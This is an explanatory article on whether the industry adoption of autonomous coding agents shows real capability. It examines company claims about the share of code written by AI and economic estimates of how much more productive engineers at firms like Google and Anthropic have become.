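# Industry adoption of autonomous coding agents as evidence of real capability

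## What coding agents are and what their adoption is said to prove

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and tests, and continues until a task is done or it needs help. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Software firms adopted coding agents quickly during 2025 and 2026. Some firms now say that AI writes most of their code, and companies describe agents that work for hours unsupervised. The products bring in billions of dollars. People now cite this adoption as evidence in an older dispute over whether today's AI methods can produce systems that do real, extended work. Some think it settles the dispute. Others doubt that adoption shows agents can do such work, or accept that agents can code but think little else follows.

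### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM alone can't open a file or run a test, so a second program, the harness, does those things for it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent use in public software projects, describes the arrangement as a loop. The harness sends the model the task description and a list of available tools, such as file search or a command line. To use a tool, the model replies with a request in a fixed format. The harness runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user's permission for a sensitive action, and adds the result to the record of the session. It then sends the whole record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies that the task is complete.

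Suppose a developer asks for a new feature and says that the tests must pass. The agent searches the code for the relevant files, makes an edit and tries to compile the program. If that fails, the agent adds the error message to its record and can use it in the next edit. So the model doesn't have to get the code right the first time, as long as each round of errors brings it closer. The weak point is deciding when to stop. If a project has few or poor tests, the agent has little to correct against, and until a person reviews the work, the only check on whether it is finished comes from the model that did it.

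Autocomplete, the earlier kind of coding tool, suggests the next lines while a person types. The person accepts or rejects each suggestion, runs the program, reads the errors and decides what to try next. An agent does most of this itself in a repeated loop. Its settings determine how much a person supervises it. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from developers who approve every action to those who let the harness accept all actions automatically.

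### From task to release

Measures of what coding agents achieve depend on which stage of software production is counted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual sequence of stages a change goes through.

An online shop's discount codes might fail when customers type them in lower case. Someone writes an issue, a short description of the fault, on the project's page. A developer or an agent takes it on and works in a branch, a separate line of the code where changes don't affect anyone else. After fixing the checkout and adding a test, the developer or agent records a commit, a saved set of changes with a brief description, which the team can later reverse. A repair might take one commit or a dozen. The developer or agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared codebase. Colleagues review it, perhaps ask for alterations,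 and then merge it, which means accepting the changes. Users may not see the fix until the team publishes a release, a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of what has changed.

The count at one of these stages can rise while the others stay the same. For example, an agent that writes 500 lines where 20 would do raises only the line count. Tools also contribute at different stages. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines. Agents that work alongside a developer produce code and whole files, and help the developer with commits and pull requests. Agents that work on their own also produce the commits and pull requests. In this scheme, none of these tools contributes to the release.

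The tools arrived in roughly that order. GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, launched its Copilot autocomplete in June 2022. From early 2025 several products turned into local agents, which work in the developer's own editor or command line while the developer watches. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced a remote agent. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a cloud machine and submits a pull request for review. Claude Code and Codex can now work either locally or remotely. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, dates a further jump to November 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model and agents became able to solve much harder coding problems. Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) forecast that 2026 would bring coordinated teams of agents, and agents that run long enough to build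 complete systems.

### What the sceptics hold

Paradigm scepticism is the view that current AI methods will not produce capable general agents. Its best-known holder is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and then left to found a rival venture, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their own actions (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). He called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants a world model, which is a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. An agent with such a model could test plans internally before acting on them.

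LeCun exempts coding and mathematics from his criticism of LLMs. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he said LLMs work so well in these fields because there "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he again said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI replays knowledge that people have already built up, according to Park (박, 2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data.

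This exception means that most of the adoption evidence doesn't count against LeCun, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. He also told Gamble that he can't understand how people even think of building agents that don't predict the consequences of their actions. By his account, coding agents are exactly that, and firms run them every day. A plausible explanation is that a coding agent can manage without foresight because it can make an edit, run the tests and undo the edit, whereas actions in a chemical plant can't be undone. If so, success in coding shows that LLM agents work where trial and error is easy, and the question becomes how much other work is like that. LeCun also has a stake here, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion on the premise that LLMs are a dead end.

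Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, called Claude Code the biggest single advance in AI since the LLM in April 2026, and took it as support for his own position. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* cites leaked source code with a central 3,167-line file that consists largely of explicit if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus argues that this makes Claude Code "neurosymbolic", a hybrid of neural networks and explicit programming, and that its success owes nothing to scaling, the practice of making models better by making them bigger. He still doesn't think the product can be trusted, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he wrote that it is "obviously not AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person).

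Marcus is right that agents depend on ordinary software, such as compilers and test suites, for much of their error correction, but he seems to give the harness too much credit. Robbes and colleagues name the LLM as the biggest contributor to an agent's performance, and the jump of November 2025 came with a new model. It is also unclear what could count against his view if any LLM with a harness is a hybrid, because every success of a coding agent would then confirm it, however much of the improvement comes from bigger and better-trained models.

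The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptics, but the label of paradigm scepticism fits them only loosely. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Agents have already reduced the work in the middle layer, the design and writing of code, but people still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models alone to change that, because the outer layers depend on judgement about users and markets and on accountability, which a society can choose to keep with humans. They add that writing code was never the main constraint, citing earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. Their position would be weakened if firms shipped important software with nobody deciding what to build or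 checking the result, but hardly by more evidence that agents write good code, which they already accept.

### The argument from adoption

Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, argued the opposite in a widely read essay in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he described models that write tens of thousands of lines, open the application, test its features and keep going until satisfied, while the developer walks away. Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that it gave no data showing that AI can write complex applications without errors. Shumer was arguing mainly from his own experience. Citing adoption figures is a natural reply to Marcus, because they record what many paying customers do, not just what one enthusiast reports. Marcus has evidently encountered this reply, since he protested in a later post that his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall"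 was never about revenue, only about whether scaling LLMs would be enough for AGI.

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Firms pay for coding agents and use them on production work, meaning software that customers or the business depend on.
2. They would not do so if the agents could not do the work. Bad code costs money, and the people using the agents are engineers who can judge the output.
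3. So the capability is real.

Those who use the adoption of coding agents as an argument against sceptics of the current AI paradigm must also show that capability in code implies capability in general. LeCun rejects that inference, and coding revenue can't establish it, however large it grows.

The argument is still appealing because paying customers have a reason to notice when a product fails. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, may not resemble real work closely, and a demonstration shows only what the company chose to show. Whether a particular piece of evidence supports the argument depends on whether the report is true, what its number counts, how much of the work people did, and whether something other than capability could explain the adoption.

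The first question is whether the adoption figures are accurate, because so many come from companies that sell coding agents. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI writes "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. A company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Such gaps can appear without anyone lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite technology executive Aaron Levie's observation that chief executives can build a quick prototype with AI and never see the other 90% of the work needed to make it a product.

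Even an accurate number may measure something other than what a reader assumes. An AI-written share, the percentage of code attributed to AI, depends on which code is counted and how it is attributed. Durations cause more confusion. Evaluators measure capability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it might finish one in ten minutes. When a company reports that an agent ran for two hours, it is reporting the agent's running time, and a slow agent that kept repeating the same steps without progress could run for just as long.

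The usual measures leave out the human share of the work, so it is easy to overlook. Cherny says he no longer makes even small edits by hand, but he could still spend long hours choosing tasks, writing instructions and throwing away bad attempts. Supervising agents can be hard work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the developer Simon Willison, who has described being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from overseeing them.

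Adoption has several other plausible explanations. Managers can impose the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a data scientist at Block, a payments company that announced 4,000 layoffs and cited AI, who said the firm "shoved AI down everyone's throats" for very limited gains in productivity. Companies may also fear their rivals. Willison (2026) quoted a warning on his blog that teams who avoid AI could be out of business before things settle. Low prices can attract customers too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun had warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI labs charge more. If he's right, some customers are buying at a price that won't last. Pressure and fear explain a first purchase better than years of renewals. Low prices could explain both, although even a cheap agent has to save more of an engineer's time than it wastes.

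Adoption can also lag behind what agents can do, and so understate it. Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses and so has an interest in this explanation, cites Ethan Mollick's argument that cautious IT departments and the urge to fit AI into existing structures hold companies back more than the models do. It also cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's "J-curve", in which a new technology brings a dip before it brings gains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, and in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) he calls diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that firms hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, and that an AI worker as able as a person would be much easier to take on. If such workers existed, he says, firms would already be spending trillions of dollars on them.

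Patel makes an exception for coding, but his reasoning and the argument from adoption both assume that spending follows ability. Anyone who uses that premise to show that agents can code has to explain why spending elsewhere is so much lower. Low adoption is weak evidence that a tool doesn't work, because habit, regulation and slow procurement can keep a capable tool out of use for years. Heavy use by people who can see a tool's mistakes is stronger evidence that it works, since they have reason to stop using a useless one.

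## Company figures for the share of code written by AI

Many software companies now announce what share of their code AI writes, and the figures have risen fast. Google's rose from over 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic's from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Such figures measure different things, though press reports often present them side by side. Some are based on the characters a programmer accepted from autocomplete, others on the lines merged into a production codebase, and many are published without a definition.

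### Google's changing measure

Google was measuring the share of its code written by AI before coding agents existed. In 2022, more than 10,000 of its developers used an early AI autocomplete tool, whose single-line suggestions supplied 2.6% of all new code, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*. By June 2024, the published figure was 50%. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) defines it as the number of characters developers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. The formula ignores pasted text. If a developer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the tool and pastes in 400 from another file, the AI-written share is 50%, although AI supplied only 30% of the added text.

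Four months later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave investors a figure half that size. He said on the October earnings call that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it (Google, 2024). The tools are very unlikely to have got worse over the summer, so Pichai was presumably using a different measure, perhaps one that included pasted code in the total.

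Pichai defined the number more clearly in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), as the share of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and put it at well over 30%. "Involves" could cover a 200-line change that contains one accepted suggestion, but Pichai didn't say whether Google counted that way. He also called the company's agent workflows early, so probably little of the 30% came from agents.

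On 22 April 2026 Pichai announced that 75% of Google's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn, as NDTV reported. Agents probably account for much of this increase. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Pichai called the new way of working "truly agentic", with engineers supervising autonomous teams of agents. But the announcement didn't specify whether the 75% was measured in characters, lines or whole changes, and the figure may still include accepted autocomplete suggestions.

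Six months later, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the 75% figure but warned against averaging it with survey estimates, which cover other people's code and use other definitions. By then, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026), Pichai had said in October that the percentage was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. There is a good case for the change, since a share can't exceed 100% however much the agents improve.

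### Microsoft, OpenAI and the companies that buy the tools

In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on stage that software had probably written "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", and immediately afterwards mentioned "some of our projects". ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development is nowhere* reported this as around 30% of Microsoft's code, while TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reported the much smaller claim of 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Nadella more likely meant new code, although his words literally cover all the code Microsoft stores, including decades of code older than any of these tools. "Software" could also include older programs that generate code by fixed rules. The remark doesn't make clear whether accepted autocomplete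 suggestions count, although at that date most AI-written code anywhere would have come from autocomplete tools or chatbots.

The OpenAI figure that Nolan reported in January 2026 covers only one researcher, who posts under the name Roon and says AI writes 100% of his code. It gives little idea of the company-wide share, because people who post about having stopped writing code are likely to be among the heaviest AI users. The same is true of Boris Cherny's account of his own work at Anthropic.

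Companies that mostly buy coding tools have also given figures, several of which TechSpot collected in spring 2026. Airbnb's chief executive said 60%, Shopify's president said well over half, and DoorDash's chief executive suggested about two-thirds. Snap put its share of new code above 65%. Robinhood estimated about 50%, while Compass and Fubo gave figures between 30% and 40%. The financial company Chime said that AI-assisted development had gone from 29% to 84% of the code it shipped in four months. Such a jump is easier to achieve when the category is "AI-assisted", because it may include code that a person largely wrote with some help from AI.

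These buyers don't have the vendors' most obvious reason to exaggerate, so their figures are a useful check on the labs'. The figures suggest that heavy use of AI for coding has spread well beyond the companies that make it. But the buyers have their own reasons to exaggerate, since a high share can make a company look modern and lean to investors and give managers a respectable explanation for cutting staff.

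### Anthropic's 90%

In an interview in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant. The 90 percent prediction clearly failed for the software industry as a whole, and ITPro said so when the six months were up. Since then, the dispute has been about whether it came true at Anthropic.

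That September Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought the prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". News articles carried the "absolutely true" statement. That month Cherny refused to give a percentage in an interview with NPR. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him saying that Claude Code wrote most of the code and that Anthropic was "still working on the science" of a precise number.

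Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the prediction. He drew on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He mainly counted lines merged into codebases that other staff might use or the company might deploy, and concluded that AI wrote around 90% of them on a minority of teams and more like 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably nearer 90% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away, though this was hard to measure. Greenblatt judged the prediction false because most people who hear "90% of the code" don't have throwaway scripts in mind. He also faulted Amodei for taking the claim back in conversation without clearly correcting it.

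Greenblatt's 50% is an estimate based partly on conversations nobody else can check, but the later figures fit it well. By January 2026, the company spokesperson was giving a range of 70% to 90%. In the spring, finance chief Krishna Rao said on a podcast that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of Anthropic's code, according to TechSpot. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report on how AI is speeding up AI development, gave a lower figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

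The report's third footnote reconciles Rao's number with this one. Anthropic's leaders include scripts and experimental code when they say 90% or more, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic says the 80% is conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude were generated automatically by ordinary programs, not written by people.

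Suppose, for example, that the system attributes 820 of 1,000 merged lines to Claude, and that of the other 180, Claude wrote 40 that the system missed, an ordinary program generated 60, and people typed 80. The official share is 82%. But Claude wrote 860 of the 940 lines that came from either Claude or a person, which is 91%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of Claude's lines the system misses or how many lines ordinary programs generate, so 91% is only a possibility, but "over 80%" and "90%-plus" can both be honest descriptions of the same company.

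The footnote omits a bias in the other direction. Nolan cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that models over-complicate code and leave dead code behind, which inflates any count by lines.

Amodei's prediction was late, even if we charitably assume he meant only Anthropic. Greenblatt expected it to take 9 to 15 months by a reasonable definition, and the figure for May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, is compatible with that. But Amodei made the prediction within weeks of a time when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code, and a forecast of 20% by the following spring would have been much less accurate.

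### Why 90% of the code isn't 90% of the value

The AI-written share of code can be high even when output has grown much less than the number of lines. Suppose a company's engineers write 100 lines a day and keep doing so after they adopt agents, which add another 900. The AI-written share is now 90%. If the agents' lines are mostly small tools and conveniences, each worth a tenth as much as an engineer's line, the 900 lines are worth as much as 90 of the engineers' lines. The company's output is then 1.9 times what it was, although it produces ten times as many lines.

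More generally, if AI writes a share *s* of the code, agents write *s*/(1 − *s*) lines for every human line. If an average agent line is worth *v* times as much as a human one, total value rises by a factor of 1 + *v* × *s*/(1 − *s*).

| AI-written share | Agent lines per human line | Gain if an agent line is worth as much as a human one | Gain if worth half as much | Gain if worth a tenth as much |
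|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 75% | 3 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 9 | 10 times | 5.5 times | 1.9 times |

The share alone doesn't determine the gain, because the value of a line matters just as much and nobody reports it. The formula also assumes that engineers keep writing as much as before. If agents instead take over 90 of the original 100 lines, the share is again 90% but the company produces nothing extra. Its engineers save the time those 90 lines used to take them, minus the time they now spend instructing the agents and checking the output.

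Greenblatt made a similar argument, and guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, it would make the company's engineers less than twice as productive. A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the code they merge, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had collapsed. The reader would have been surprised by anything less than a fourfold gain. But code can work perfectly and still add little value. Greenblatt mentions web interfaces for viewing the results of experiments, which staff now produce in greater numbers because they take so little effort to build. Engineers presumably wrote the most valuable code first when writing code took more effort, so the extra code will tend to be worth less per line even if agents write it flawlessly.

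The figure of a tenth was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, and some neglected work is worth more. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and presents this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. But the company also says its eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In 2025, Pichai put the AI-written share of Google's code at about 30%, but estimated that AI had made the company's engineering about 10% faster.

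### How far to trust the figures

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell coding agents, and a high share of AI-written code is good advertising for them. Amodei also had his own prediction to defend. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on a question as simple as this one. He does believe specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, because those claims go through more checks.

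The figures seem to have depended at least as much on the setting as on the speaker. Cherny wouldn't give NPR a percentage in October 2025, but by January he was putting the share at nearly 100% on social media, above the range his company's spokesperson gave. Nadella's "maybe" and Rao's "90%-plus" were also informal remarks. They are good evidence that the true share was large, but too imprecise to establish whether it was 70% or 95%. That difference matters a great deal in the value calculation above, because agents write a little over two lines for each human line at 70% and 19 at 95%.

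Pichai made his 2024 and 2025 statements on earnings calls, where errors are riskier for a company. American investors can sue over materially false statements, so Google probably didn't make up its 25% figure. But the risk of a lawsuit does less to prevent a flattering definition, because a court would struggle to call a claim false when nobody has said what is being counted. The phrase "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" could describe several quite different measurements.

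The figures in Chandra and Tabachnyk and in Anthropic's report are more useful because both sources define what they count. Anthropic also published a lower number than its executives were quoting, which counts in its favour. But the number is still a company's count of its own private code, which outsiders can't repeat, and a high share helps the report's argument.

Even a carefully measured share can be high because managers want it to be. Meta has set formal targets for AI use in its engineering teams, according to TechSpot's article on Google. An Amazon engineer told NPR that management encouraged staff to use AI in all parts of their work, even where there was no good reason to, though Amazon says it doesn't require AI use. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes Google staff joking among themselves that the AI is bad at coding and makes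 their jobs harder, while Pichai promotes the 75% figure. Jokes are weak evidence, and people complain about tools they depend on. But some engineers probably use an agent for changes they could have made faster by hand, and each of those changes raises the AI-written share.

### What a high share does establish

Pressure and self-promotion can't easily explain why Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The company also had strong reasons to use its own models in 2024, when Claude's share was in the low single digits. The early count may have missed some code that engineers pasted in from a chatbot, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The change in 2025 was that Claude could edit files and run code itself. A company that merges code has decided to depend on it, and if most agent-written code were broken, Anthropic's products would have suffered quickly. The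 figures therefore show that coding agents write large amounts of code that passes these companies' own process for merging.

How much that proves depends on how strict the process is. Cherny told NPR that an engineer should review every line. But he also reported shipping 27 pull requests in one day, all written by Claude. Over a ten-hour day, that is about 22 minutes each, including the time to decide what to ask for. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers had let those bugs through, so merging never guaranteed that code was correct, whoever wrote it. If companies let agents approve changes as well as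 write them, merging will become weaker evidence of quality, and the rate of failures after release will matter more.

The share also doesn't measure human supervision. If an engineer breaks a feature into 40 small instructions and the AI writes every line of the final version, the feature's AI-written share is still 100%.

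## How much faster a lab's engineers work: estimates from their output

Engineers who let an agent write most of their code might get several times as much done as before, or hardly any more. Two figures from Anthropic are more direct evidence of the change in output than the share of code written by AI. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also polled 130 staff on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then unavailable to the public, as they would have without AI.

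### Eight times the code, four times the output

Lines of code merged per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code and not just suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. That timing makes agents the likely cause. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But the company says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have one less obvious reason to pad their code. The figure is also an average across contributors, so a few engineers who each run many agents could account for much of the rise.

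The poll has different weaknesses. Staff chose whether to answer, and they were guessing how a week without AI would have gone. Anthropic itself expects the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt complained that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain. It could mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, or only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. These claims are very different because people choose different work when they have AI. Greenblatt guessed in April 2026, with low confidence, that the gain under the first definition was about 1.55 times, and he thought informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

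### Which tasks to count

AI speeds up some tasks more than others, and people then spend more of their time on the tasks it makes cheap. A note by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, shows how this complicates any estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output. It separates three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer a typical day's work from before AI would take without AI than with it.
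- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose to do now that they have AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output has become, after they have rearranged their time.

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other four writing four pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer keeps the same timetable and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33, while the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The uplift in value lies between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

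The three figures are close together because AI has only doubled the speed of one task. They spread out if a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one:

| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering for a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts all the time those tasks would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have spent that time on them. The ordering can fail when people misjudge where AI helps them.

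METR staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it take so little effort. Claude's 800 error fixes at Anthropic resemble one. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, so they count as four years of work on the new-task measure. But Anthropic would presumably never have assigned an engineer to the job for that long. The fixes had some value to the company, but probably much less than four years of an engineer's time.

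Anthropic's poll asked staff about projects they would have worked on regardless, which is close to asking about uplift on old tasks. If their answers were accurate, the gain in value would be more than fourfold. But Anthropic says many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties, and someone answering quickly could easily have been thinking of everything they produced in the past week, including the dashboards and side projects.

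### From lines of code to uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started instead from the merged code. He asked what an eightfold rise in it implies for a researcher's total output, using Greenblatt's demanding definition. Coding is only part of the job, so the answer depends on how code combines with thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues.

Kwa's simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

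output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves everything else as it was. The second term then cancels when the new output is divided by the old, and the uplift U is

U = M^β

If the amount of code rises eightfold (M = 8) and β = 0.5, total output rises by a factor of U = √8, or about 2.83. Each doubling of the code raises total output by about 41%, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

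The result depends heavily on β. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding, the same eightfold rise would give an uplift of only 1.87. Kwa uses 50% because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 9% to 61% for developers, which would give an uplift between 1.2 and 3.6. Nobody has published the figure for Anthropic, and this range may not apply there, because its researchers may not resemble those developers and Kwa's "coding" may include debugging and testing.

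### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Cobb–Douglas also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 1. If the true value is lower, the scarcer input limits output more, and producing much more code adds little while ideas and experiments stay scarce. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the whole estimate depends on this assumption.

Kwa found that it doesn't, at least for an eightfold rise, because engineers decide how much code to write, and the amount they choose is evidence of what code is worth to them.

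If the elasticity is 0.5, code is a poor replacement for other work. In Kwa's model, engineers would then write eight times as much code only if coding became 23 times faster per hour. They would cut coding from half of their time to 17% and spend the saved hours on other work, doing about 1.7 times as much of it as before. The uplift would be 2.75.

Suppose the elasticity is 2, so that code replaces other work easily. Engineers would move towards coding until it took up 83% of their time. Much of the eightfold rise in code would come from more time spent coding, and coding would be only 4.8 times faster per hour. Other work would shrink to about a third of its old level. The uplift would be 2.91, almost the same as before.

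The two effects cancel so neatly partly by luck. Kwa shows that for elasticities near 1, the effect on ln U is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when ln M = 2, or M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure is close to that. With a twentyfold rise in code, the same equations would give an uplift of 4.5 at an elasticity of 1 and 3.4 at 0.5. If merged code keeps growing at the recent pace, the estimate will soon depend on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

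The eightfold rise also rules out the most pessimistic case, in which code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. In that case, engineers who had spent half their time on each could at most double both, however fast the agents were, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much code. This reasoning assumes that engineers divide their time sensibly and that a line merged in 2026 is worth about as much as one merged in 2024.

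### How the uplift could be below two

Kwa names three plausible ways in which the true figure could fall below two.

Agents may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the 8-fold rise in merged code to a 4.4-fold rise in real code and gives an uplift of about 2.1. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI already wrote most of the merged code in late 2025, when the amount per person was 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters, and a switch from human to AI authors can't account for most of that growth. New models could still be wordier than old ones, though, and Kwa concedes that code may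 bloat further once researchers no longer have time to read it.

The extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. His formulas already assume that extra code is worth less and less, so its low value is a further objection only if people write more of it than the formulas predict.

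They might do that if they allocate their time poorly. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and a company may encourage it. People can also be wrong about what helps them. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about as much. Anthropic's staff have much more practice with better tools, but they could still spend time on side projects that are more enjoyable than valuable.

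A variant of the model allows for some of this by assuming that AI speeds up work on low-stakes code much more than work on high-stakes code. For plausible mixes of the two, the estimated uplift is 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after the correction for wordiness. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

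Others at METR disagree. Kwa quotes one of them, Nate Rush, who accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is nearer 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". He is also less sure than Kwa about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past year, so the average could shift as different kinds of staff start or stop coding.

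The simple formula shows how much these disagreements matter:

| Real rise in code | Uplift if coding was 30% of the job | Uplift if coding was 50% of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (every line counts) | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| 4.4 times (Kwa's correction for wordiness) | 1.56 | 2.09 |
| 2.5 times (Rush's guess) | 1.32 | 1.58 |

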